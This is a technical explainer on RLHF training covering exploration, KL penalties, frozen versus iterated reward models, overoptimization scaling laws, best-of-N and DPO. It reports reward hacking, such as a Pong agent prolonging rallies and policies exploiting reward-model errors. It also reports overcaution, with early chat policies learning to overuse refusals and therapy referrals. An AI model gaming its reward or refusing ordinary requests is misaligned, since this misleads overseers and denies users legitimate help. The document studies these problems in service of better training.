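A language model has no unknown environment to discover, because each token it writes is simply added to the text. It still has to discover which responses score well, and it can learn only from responses it writes. How much exploration this takes depends on where training starts. The 2017 agents started from random moves, while a pretrained language model already writes fluent text.

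### Starting from random moves

The first clips people saw in 2017 came from these untrained agents, which limited what they could teach. A judge can pick the better of two poor attempts but cannot express a preference for a winning shot that neither clip shows.

A policy-gradient agent explores because it draws its actions at random from the policy's probabilities, so it sometimes tries an unlikely one. This randomness fades as training favours some actions over others. An entropy bonus slows the fading by rewarding the policy for staying random. It adds a small multiple of the entropy to the objective:

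$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a).$$

With two actions, the entropy is 0.69 when they are equally likely, 0.33 when the split is 90% to 10%, and 0 when the policy always picks the same one.

On Atari, Christiano and colleagues kept the standard entropy bonus, with a coefficient of 0.01. On the robot tasks they added a bonus, with a coefficient of 0.001 for Swimmer and 0.01 for the other robots. TRPO normally relies on its limit on each update to keep the policy exploring, but they judged that this might not be enough when the reward keeps changing. For example, if an early reward model has led the policy to choose one of two actions 99% of the time, and later comparisons show that the other is better, the policy still tries the better action only once in a hundred steps, so it is slow to learn to prefer it.

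In Enduro, random exploration mostly failed because random driving rarely passes another car. Synthetic labels did not solve this because they only reflect the score. When points are rare, both clips in a pair often earn nothing, and the labelling program records a tie. A person can still see that one car is closing in on the car ahead while the other is falling behind. The contractors rewarded such progress, so the reward model could guide the agent before it had learned to overtake.

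The choice of algorithm mattered too. Ibarz and colleagues list a score of 0 on Enduro for the 2017 agent with 5,500 synthetic labels, and 1,600 for their own deep Q-network with 6,800. Unlike the 2017 agent, a deep Q-network explores by choosing a completely random action some of the time. On BeamRider, however, the deep Q-network scored 3,000 and the 2017 agent scored 10,000.

### Adding demonstrations on Atari

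Ibarz and colleagues argued that random exploration guided by preferences reaches too few situations. If the clips all show similar play, the agent learns little from people's comparisons of them. They therefore gave the agent a better starting point from recordings of an expert game tester playing three to nine episodes of each game.

Training began with imitation, in which the network learned to rate the expert's action above every other action by a fixed margin. The agent then played, an annotator compared 500 pairs of clips of its play, and the reward model trained on those comparisons. After the agent trained on the demonstrations a second time, the main loop ran 500 times. In each iteration, the agent played 100,000 steps with the reward model held fixed, the annotator compared some of the new clips, and the reward model trained again. The agent kept the expert's moves in its memory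 throughout, so imitation continued alongside reinforcement learning.

One version also produced labels without an annotator, by pairing each of the first 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration as better. This also taught the reward model about parts of the game the agent had not reached.

Most of the experiments used synthetic labels. The table gives average game scores with the full 6,800 labels. The third column includes the automatic labels, and the last column shows how the same algorithm did when trained on the game's real score.

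| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Preferences only | Demonstrations and preferences | Demonstrations and real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from extra labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
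| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |

Demonstrations helped most in games that are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that most pairs of clips tie, and an agent trained on preferences alone learned nothing useful. On Qbert, 1,100 labels with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 labels alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

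In Enduro the demonstrations hurt performance, because the expert played worse than the agent could learn to play alone. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the imitation gradually, which raised scores on Enduro but lowered them on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Keeping an agent close to its starting behaviour helps when that behaviour would be hard to rediscover, but hinders it from learning better behaviour that is very different. The KL penalty in language-model RLHF involves the same trade-off.

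People guided exploration less effectively here than in Enduro in 2017. The annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, but the resulting rewards trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues call these traps "reward pits". In Montezuma's Revenge the annotator also penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Demonstrations guided the agent more consistently.

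### What a pretrained model writes

InstructGPT learned in a similar order, first by imitating people's responses and then from comparisons. But even before this imitation, a pretrained language model has a far better starting point than an Atari agent.

Nearly all of the roughly $10^{113}$ possible 24-token continuations are gibberish. If the policy had started with random weights, Ziegler and colleagues could have run two million episodes without seeing one readable sentence, and labellers would have had no basis for preferring one sample to another. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on fluent text. If it typically gives each token it writes a probability of 0.42, a whole continuation has a probability of about $0.42^{24}$, or one in a billion, and the model spreads most of its probability over roughly a billion continuations. That is still a lot of variety, but a tiny fraction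 of $10^{113}$.

To improve the quality of its text, Ziegler and colleagues narrowed the starting policy further by lowering its temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens. At the temperature of 0.7 they used for stories, probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. They used this policy as both the starting point and the reference model, so unlikely tokens were sampled less often and also incurred a larger KL penalty.

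### The KL penalty as entropy bonus and leash

The KL penalty does the job of the 2017 entropy bonus as well as keeping the policy near text that the reward model can judge. Stiennon and colleagues add that it discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of response. Splitting the logarithm separates the two roles:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} = \beta H(\pi) + \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log \rho(y \mid x).$$

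The first term on the right is the entropy bonus from 2017, now applied to whole responses. The second term keeps the policy close to the reference model by lowering the reward whenever the policy writes text that is unlikely under that model.

If the reference model gave every response the same probability, the second term would be constant and only the entropy bonus would remain. The 2017 bonus is therefore a KL penalty whose reference is a uniformly random policy. That works for a joystick with a few positions, but for text it would reward the policy for choosing evenly among 50,257 tokens, which produces gibberish.

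The entropy bonus and the KL penalty can push the policy in opposite directions. Suppose the reference model gives three possible responses to a prompt probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. An entropy bonus alone would push the policy towards giving each response a probability of one third. The KL penalty is $0.48\beta$ for that uniform policy and zero for a policy that copies the reference model. The penalty therefore preserves the variety the reference model already has, but it does not encourage the policy to try responses the reference model would not write.

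### The best policy under the penalty

The reward and the penalty together determine a best policy, which has an exact formula:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \rho(y' \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

The formula holds because, at the optimum, the penalized reward $r - \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$ must be the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability to the first would improve the objective. Solving for $\pi$ gives $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$ times a constant, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

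Suppose the three responses above have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and $\beta = 1$. Their weights are $0.70 \times 1 = 0.70$, $0.25 \times e \approx 0.68$ and $0.05 \times e^3 \approx 1.00$. Dividing by the total of 2.38 gives probabilities of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. The best response is now the most likely, but the policy still writes the others more than half the time. The penalized reward is 0.87 for all three, consistent with the argument above.

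Now add a fourth response that the reference model would write once in a billion attempts, with a reward of 10.

| Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, $\beta = 1$ | Best policy, $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.29 | Below 0.00001 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | Below 0.00001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00003 |
| 0.000000001 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.99997 |

At $\beta = 1$ the best policy still almost never produces the fourth response, because producing it every time would incur a penalty of $\ln 10^9 \approx 20.7$, more than twice its reward. At $\beta = 0.25$ the penalty falls to about 5.2, and the best policy produces that response almost every time.

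A policy that starts at the reference model is unlikely to learn to give the fourth response, even though that response is best under the objective. The chance of drawing it even once in two million samples for this prompt is about 0.2%, and the policy gradient cannot reinforce a response that is never sampled.

Stiennon and colleagues set the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.05. Under the best policy for that value, a response with a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference model needs a reward lead of only $0.05 \times 20.7 \approx 1.04$ points to become as probable as a response the reference model is nearly certain to write. With that lead, people would be expected to prefer the less likely response about 74% of the time. The penalty alone would permit very large changes, so the result of training also depends on which responses the policy samples and how long it trains.

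### Why rare responses can still be within reach

The example treats each response as if the policy stored a separate probability for it, but a neural network computes all these probabilities from shared weights. An update that makes one cheerful continuation more probable therefore also raises the probability of cheerful continuations the policy has never sampled.

Counting exact strings is also a mistake, because exploration depends on whether the policy ever samples a given kind of response. If a typical 24-token continuation has a probability of one in a billion, the policy will hardly ever draw that particular one, but it will constantly draw others much like it.

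A response can be rare because it combines many mildly unusual choices. Suppose it contains ten, each with a probability of one in eight. The probability of all ten together is about one in a billion, but the policy often writes responses containing one or two of them. If each choice improves the score a little, training raises their probabilities one by one. Once each has a probability of 0.7, all ten appear together in about 3% of responses.

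This route fails if the choices raise the reward only when made together. A mathematical proof that needs an unusual first step may score no better than a wrong answer until every later step is right, so the first step alone earns no extra reward. Similarly, Montezuma's Revenge is difficult because the agent has to do many things correctly before it earns any points.

### Comparing trained policies with the optimum

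Ziegler and colleagues used this formula to estimate the best achievable score in their test with the review classifier. They weighted each continuation drawn from the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$. In the example with three responses, 100 draws would contain the responses about 70, 25 and 5 times, and the weighted average reward at $\beta = 1$ would be about 1.55, compared with 0.40 for the reference model.

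Because this estimate is built from the reference model's own samples, it leaves out responses that the model almost never writes. Such responses therefore cannot explain why their policies fell short of the estimate after two million episodes. The policies had not yet made the most of responses that were easy to find. For the same reason, the comparison cannot show whether much better responses existed that nobody sampled.

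The estimate reweights samples from the reference model to imitate another policy. As a rule of thumb, this takes around $e^D$ samples per prompt for a policy at a divergence of $D$ nats, or about 22,000 at 10 nats. Ziegler and colleagues' policies kept earning higher rewards beyond the range they could check this way, though their text became less natural. Step-by-step training can therefore reach policies that would take too many samples to reach by sampling from the reference model and picking the best results.

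### Choosing what people compare

A system can also explore on purpose, by looking for behaviour whose quality it is unsure about. The 2017 work used its ensemble only to choose which clips of past play people would label, and this had no clear advantage over choosing at random. Ziegler and colleagues proposed something similar for text. Because their reward model is trained by ordinary supervised learning, any standard method for picking informative examples could be used to select from the current policy's responses. They suggested, for example, choosing responses by their entropy or looking for ones that differ from those already labelled.

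*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) uses uncertainty to guide the system's behaviour. Thompson sampling keeps a range of estimates that fit the data so far, draws one at random and acts as if it were correct. Suppose people have compared response A many times, and its estimated reward is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1, while B's is 0.5 with a standard error of 1.0. A random draw puts B ahead about 31% of the time, so the system often tries it. If further comparisons leave B's estimate at 0.5 but reduce its standard error to 0.1, the system almost never tries it.

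Feng and Fu prove that the total shortfall from the best policy grows in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode falls to a tenth when there are a hundred times as many episodes. Learning from a fixed set of comparisons requires assuming that the data already cover good behaviour well enough, and exploring during training removes that assumption. The proof requires that the class of functions being learned contains the true one, and the main analysis takes the transition dynamics as known, which they are for text. Sampling from the full range of plausible functions is much harder for a network with billions of weights.

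Based on their analysis, they suggest comparing a trajectory from the newest policy with one from an older policy, instead of drawing both from the same policy. This balances trying new behaviour against using what the system already knows. Stiennon and colleagues did something similar when they collected summaries for comparison from the current policy, the initial policy, human-written references and several baselines.

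### Does training find what the starting model rarely writes?

Some of the most direct recent evidence comes from mathematics, where a program checks the answers. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that game agents start from random policies, while language models start with probabilities sharply peaked around certain solutions. If the best solutions lie outside those peaks, they argue, standard training tends to settle on a nearby solution that is good but not the best.

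They measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A model that solves each problem in a set on 5% of attempts has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of over 99%. If training makes it solve 60% of the problems every time and the rest never, pass@1 rises to 60%, but pass@100 falls to 60%. Jiang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which reinforcement learning raised pass@1 while pass@k stagnated or fell below that of the untrained model. This suggests that training often makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find.

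Their explanation holds even when the samples include the best response. Suppose a policy writes a response worth 0.6 with probability 0.70, a worthless one with probability 0.299 and the best one, worth 1, with probability 0.001. The average reward is 0.42, so both the good and the best response are above average. But the update reinforces each in proportion to how often the policy writes it. After one update with a learning rate of 1, the probability of the good response rises to about 0.75 and that of the best one falls from 0.00100 to 0.00095, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

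Jiang and colleagues therefore replace the average reward with a risk-seeking objective that gives extra weight to high rewards:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta r}\big].$$

As $\eta$ approaches zero this becomes the ordinary average, and as $\eta$ grows it approaches the highest reward the policy can obtain. Only the advantages change. For four sampled responses with rewards of 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 1, GRPO's group average gives weights of −0.55, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. At $\eta = 4$, the new weights are about −0.24, −0.11, −0.11 and 0.45, so the two responses with reward 0.6 now lose probability and only the best one gains.

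The first test of the idea was a bandit problem with 100 possible actions. The best action had a reward of 1.0, another had a reward of 0.6, and the policy initially favored the second. Ordinary training stayed with that action. Training with $\eta$ of 4 or more reached the best action, although very large values slowed it down. A problem with 100 actions is much easier to search than text, because even a rarely chosen action is eventually sampled. In text, a good response may never be sampled, and then no choice of weights can help.

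They then trained five language models on mathematical reasoning and evaluated them on six benchmarks, drawing 1,024 solutions per problem on five of them and 32 on the largest. The risk-seeking version of GRPO consistently had a higher pass@k than both ordinary GRPO and the untrained models, and its pass@1 matched or exceeded ordinary GRPO's. Training can therefore make some rare solutions more common, but the results do not establish that the untrained models were unable to produce them. An untrained model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average would still fail all 1,024 attempts about 60% of the time. Five of the benchmarks also have only 30 or 40 problems each.

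The search is riskier when the reward is learned from human preferences. A program that checks mathematics gives a rare answer a high score because the answer is correct. A reward model may give a rare response a high score because the response is excellent, or it may score the response wrongly because it is unlike anything the labellers judged. A risk-seeking objective would reinforce the response in either case.

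## Why was the reward model frozen, and what did that change?

People can compare only behaviour they have seen, and training keeps producing new behaviour. The 2017 system therefore collected new comparisons throughout training. Language model researchers instead came to fit the reward model first and keep it fixed while training the policy. This is much easier to run, but as training continues, the policy can learn behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

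### When all the labels come first

To test how much the later labels mattered, Christiano and colleagues trained a version of the system whose reward model received labels only for clips from the start of training. A program supplied these labels by comparing about 5,000 pairs of clips per game and 700 per robot task. This version performed poorly. Its reward model captured only part of the true reward, and policies that maximized this partial reward could behave bizarrely. In Pong, for example, the agent played long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events endlessly.

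The likely reason is that an untrained Pong agent misses almost every ball, so clips of its play teach the reward model a lot about losing points and very little about winning them. If the model gives −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else, including a won point, an endless rally earns 0. Winning the point also earns 0, but the next serve brings a new chance of losing, so the agent does best by never ending the rally.

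Christiano and colleagues blame a shift in the occupancy distribution, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state. The reward model learns to be accurate on the states the initial policy visits, but the trained policy collects its reward in the states it visits. If an event appears in one clip in 1,000 at the start of training and in half of all clips later, only about ten of the 10,000 clips in the 5,000 early comparisons show it. Ten clips barely affect the fit, yet the model's score for that event soon determines most of the policy's reward.

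Labels collected during training correct this. Once the agent can keep a rally going, it occasionally wins a point by accident, and a judge comparing that clip with an uneventful rally will prefer it. Christiano and colleagues concluded that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

### Retraining during a language-model run

Ziegler and colleagues at first followed this advice. In their main summarization runs, they trained the reward model before the first episode and retrained it 19 times while the policy trained. Each time, they started again from the original language model with a new final layer and made one pass through all the labels so far. The number of labels they required before episode $n$ was

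$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right],$$

where $N_0$ is the number collected before training and $N$ is the final total. By the halfway point, 75% of the later labels had to be in, so labelling slowed down over the run, as it had in 2017. If the labellers fell behind, the policy stopped and waited for them.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained policies "offline", with all labels collected in advance on samples from the original language model. On the style tasks, labellers split 50–50 between the offline and online policies for positive text and preferred the online policy 52% of the time for descriptive text. They suggest that these tasks need very few labels, since earlier work had found a pretrained model can learn to recognize sentiment from a handful of examples.

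When both versions were trained on 60,000 labels, labellers preferred the online version's summaries to the offline version's on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the paper's table of human evaluations. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit without explaining the difference. The authors may have confused this figure with how often the trained model copied whole sentences on Reddit, which was also 71%.

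The advantage is less certain than it looks because results vary between training runs. Each comparison used 1,024 texts, so the sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points. But in the same table, a Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels lost 60% of the time to one trained on 30,000. Extra labels should not make a policy worse, so chance differences between runs can apparently shift the result by ten points or more. Ziegler and colleagues had only one run of each kind, and they warn that the online version's lead on an automatic measure of word overlap may be largely noise.

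### Why researchers moved to batches

Despite this result, Ziegler and colleagues recommended against fully online collection for practical reasons. A single distributed system had to gather labels, train the reward model and train the policy, and a fault in any part broke the whole run. Faults were also hard to find, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to debug one part, then switch back.

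The third reason was label quality. Collecting labels during training kept the reward model up to date with the policy, but the company supplying the labellers had to check their work quickly enough to keep up. By the time it identified a careless labeller, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had finished. They partly blame this for their failure to catch the labellers' preference for copied sentences.

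Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting labels in batches instead. People compare samples from the pretrained model, and the reward model trains on their choices. The researchers then freeze the reward model and train the policy against it. When that training ends, people compare samples from the new policy, and the cycle repeats. Retraining the reward model from scratch on all the labels takes little compute, because there are few human labels compared with the policy's samples. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work on dialogue by Li and colleagues, who found in simulation that batched and online training performed similarly.

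Stiennon and colleagues moved entirely to batches, training four successive versions of the reward model, each on all the labels collected so far. The labels covered summaries written by humans, supervised models and increasingly optimized policies. Some of these policies used best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The table shows how far from the supervised model the labels extended, measured by KL divergence.

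| Reward model | Comparisons | Most optimized source of summaries | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | Supervised model | 0 nats |
| Second | 41,914 | Best of 8 | 1.2 nats |
| Third | 47,145 | Best of 63 | 3.2 nats |
| Fourth | About 64,700 | Reinforcement learning policy | 19.0 nats |

The final policies ended 18 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 nats (6.7 billion) from their supervised models, so people had judged summaries from policies at least as far away. This does not guarantee that the reward model was accurate on the final summaries, because two policies can move the same distance in different directions. But the frozen model had already learned from the output of earlier policies, since about 23% of its comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

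Stiennon and colleagues sampled these batches from whichever policies seemed most useful at the time, without a systematic plan. Because they collected labels over a long project, the labellers' standards could have drifted. Most batches therefore included some comparisons of the supervised model's summaries with human-written ones, and the labellers' choices between them stayed roughly constant.

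### Training too hard against a fixed model

Over-optimization means raising the reward model's score so far that people like the results less. Stiennon and colleagues tested for it by training policies against their third reward model with different KL penalty coefficients. Policies trained with coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the supervised model. The furthest policy was about 250 nats away.

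Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. With light optimization, people liked the summaries more. As the policies moved further from the supervised model, human preference fell short of the reward model's predictions and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Over at most 48 tokens, a divergence of 250 nats is more than 5 nats per token, so a typical token was over 180 times as probable as under the supervised model. The comparisons used to train this reward model had included no summaries from policies with a divergence beyond about 3 nats.

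Measuring this curve precisely with human judges would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. The researchers then trained a policy against each proxy and tracked its gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

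$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constant $a$ sets how quickly the score rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly over-optimization pulls it down. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is about 20 nats, and returns to its starting value at about 148 nats. The proxy's score keeps rising past that peak, so it doesn't reveal the decline. If $b$ is 0.3 instead, the gold score peaks at 3.09, at about 106 nats.

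Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, which declined smoothly enough to predict the peak for a given model size. More labels also helped, although the relationship was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Making four passes through the same labels did not improve the gold score, while one pass through four times as many labels improved it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

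Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways a proxy can fail, one of which is noise. If the proxy score is the true quality plus random error, and both vary equally, half of the apparent gain from choosing a high-scoring response is luck. This makes the improvement smaller than predicted but never turns it into a loss. They attribute the decline after the peak mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always be better among the labelled responses, so the proxy rewards length even when answers have become far too long. The Pong agent failed in the same way, because its reward model was roughly right about early play but wrong about the play that the model led to.

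The gold model is also a language model, and its errors may overlap with the proxy's. The experiment measures how far a proxy's scores depart from the gold model's, so it leaves out cases in which the gold model's scores don't match what people want.

Overoptimization can happen even without a reward model to freeze. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. The same formula fits their results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A policy can overoptimize whenever it keeps moving away from the existing comparisons and no new ones are collected.

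### Distance in place of new labels

Fresh labels extend the range of behaviour in which the reward model is reliable, while the KL penalty keeps the policy within the range that existing labels cover. The 2017 researchers could hardly have used such a penalty, because an agent held close to its initial random play would never have learned Pong.

The penalty doesn't make the reward model more accurate. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and found that a policy trained with it got the same gold score as one trained without it that had moved the same distance. In their set-up, the penalty therefore worked like ending the training early, though they caution that this result may depend on their training settings. The penalty also doesn't show how far a policy can move before its outputs get worse. Stiennon and colleagues needed human judgments of policies at several distances to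 find that point for their summaries.

How far a policy can safely move should depend on how many labels there are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the average gain in true quality over the starting policy is at most

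$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt.

The second term comes from counting the labeled responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the labels give no information about any others. The policy can do no better than pick the best response in the data that suits the prompt, and the best of many random draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If every response suited every prompt, 10,000 comparisons would justify a budget of about 9.9 nats and 100,000 would justify about 12.2, so ten times the labels would raise the largest possible improvement by only 11%. If one response in 1,000 suited a given prompt, 10,000 comparisons would justify only about 3 nats.

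They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons of responses from one fixed policy. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But the proof assumes that the choice of which responses to compare contains no information about their quality. Batched collection breaks this assumption by design, because each new batch comes from a policy that earlier labels have improved. The slow logarithmic growth therefore limits a single round of label collection, and later rounds may do better.

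### Chat models with new labels every week

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers held conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. About once a week, the researchers trained new reward models on all the data and new policies against them, then gave the new policies to the crowdworkers. They call this "iterated online" training, but the reward model did not change while a policy trained, so it was batched training with frequent batches.

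Their reason was that the reward model became less reliable at high scores, where it had seen few examples. To check this, they split the comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two models scored the policy about equally for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model.

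New policies gave better replies, but these were harder to judge. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between replies from early models, and on 67% of those from the newest policies. Training also makes a policy's replies less varied, so there could be little to compare in the next batch. The researchers therefore deployed several versions at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

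To test whether the new labels helped, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the early models. The other used the same number, split evenly between early models, best-of-$N$ samples and the refreshed policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Dataset size can't explain the preference, so labels on better replies were more useful than the same number of labels on early ones. But the test compared only one pair of runs, judged only on helpfulness, and it didn't isolate the effect of refreshing the policy, because a third of the second policy's data came from best-of-$N$ sampling.

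Bai and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.001. Since the divergence was usually below 100 nats, the penalty seldom exceeded 0.1 points, and they thought it might be unnecessary. They used the same coefficient in runs without new labels, so weekly labelling does not explain why the penalty could be so weak.

New labels do not help if crowdworkers are asked the wrong question. Earlier in the project, many policies answered any mildly sensitive message by recommending therapy or professional help. When testing for harm, crowdworkers had tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two replies. The conversations therefore became more harmful as they went on, and the reward model's training data included few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. Simple refusals scored very highly, so the policies learned to overuse them. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed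 this. The researchers partly fixed it by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and they planned to have crowdworkers pick the best reply instead of the worst.

### How much do repeated rounds add?

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. If the policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a newly trained reward model for each step, the formula applies to each step separately. The total gold score is then

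$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

The extra term is the gain from new labels. In the earlier illustration, with $a = 1$, $b = 0.4$ and $d = 4.48$, two rounds would raise the score from 1.79 to about 3.03. This prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up, but Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. Taken literally, the formula also implies that ten rounds, each stopped at its peak, would bring ten times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the steps become too small.

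Language models are usually trained with the reward model held fixed during each policy run. The main reason, given in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), is that updating a large language model is expensive. The paper therefore assumes a few large batches of labels instead of an update after every comparison. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated rounds as effective but "expensive and time-consuming".

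Much less is known about how many rounds developers of large chat models now run. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA-2 projects with showing that repeated rounds can improve a model significantly, but notes that the projects' data and training details are not fully public. A company can freeze the reward model during each run and still update it many times between runs before releasing a product.

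Ziegler and colleagues' summarization test and Bai and colleagues' chat test, both of which used human labels, suggest that it is better to collect some labels from improved policies, though each test rests on very few runs. Neither compared retraining the reward model during a run with retraining it between runs. The argument that retraining between runs works just as well rests mainly on Li and colleagues' simulation and on the practical problems online training caused.

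## Can the reinforcement learning step be replaced by something simpler?

Training the policy is the most complicated part of language-model RLHF because PPO needs a critic, careful tuning and a lot of compute. But a pretrained policy already writes fluent text, and each response is a complete episode, so trainers can skip PPO. They can instead pick the best of several samples from the existing policy, or fit the policy directly to people's comparisons. Both methods work for text but are much harder to apply to games and robots.

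### Choosing the best of many samples

Best-of-$N$ sampling generates $N$ responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without training the policy. Stiennon and colleagues used it to collect summaries for labelling and, with $N$ up to 2,048, to test how well a score still tracks summary quality under strong selection for high scores.

We can calculate exactly how far this moves the output from the starting model. Suppose a response outscores a share $u$ of what the starting model writes. Best-of-$N$ outputs it only if the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, so its probability changes by a factor of $Nu^{N-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses gives

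$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

That is 6.6 nats for $N = 2{,}048$. Matching the 14 nats that the larger PPO summarizer reached would take about 3.3 million samples per post.

However, Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-$N$ and PPO reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, even though the PPO policy had moved further from the starting model. Some of PPO's movement therefore did not increase the reward.

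Best-of-$N$ can still over-optimize. When Stiennon and colleagues used it to maximize ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked early and at a much lower level than with their reward models. Searching hard for high values of a flawed score causes this problem with or without reinforcement learning.

The main drawback of best-of-$N$ is that it has to generate and score $N$ responses every time someone uses the model, while reinforcement learning needs a lot of compute only once, during training. Best-of-$N$ also depends on a good starting policy, because even the best of 2,048 games by a random Pong agent would almost certainly be a loss.

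### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) changes the policy but needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Usually we know the reward and want the policy. DPO solves the equation in the other direction, for the reward:

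$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for text, because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for each and cancels. If $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected,

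$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right].$$

The last step is to put the policy we are training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and use the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

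The earlier example with three responses shows that the rewards can be recovered, up to a constant, from the policy and the reference model. The reference probabilities were 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the rewards were 0, 1 and 3, and the best policy at $\beta = 1$ had probabilities of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. The log ratios of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's are −0.87, 0.13 and 2.13. Each is $\log Z = 0.87$ below the true reward, so the differences between them match the differences between the rewards.

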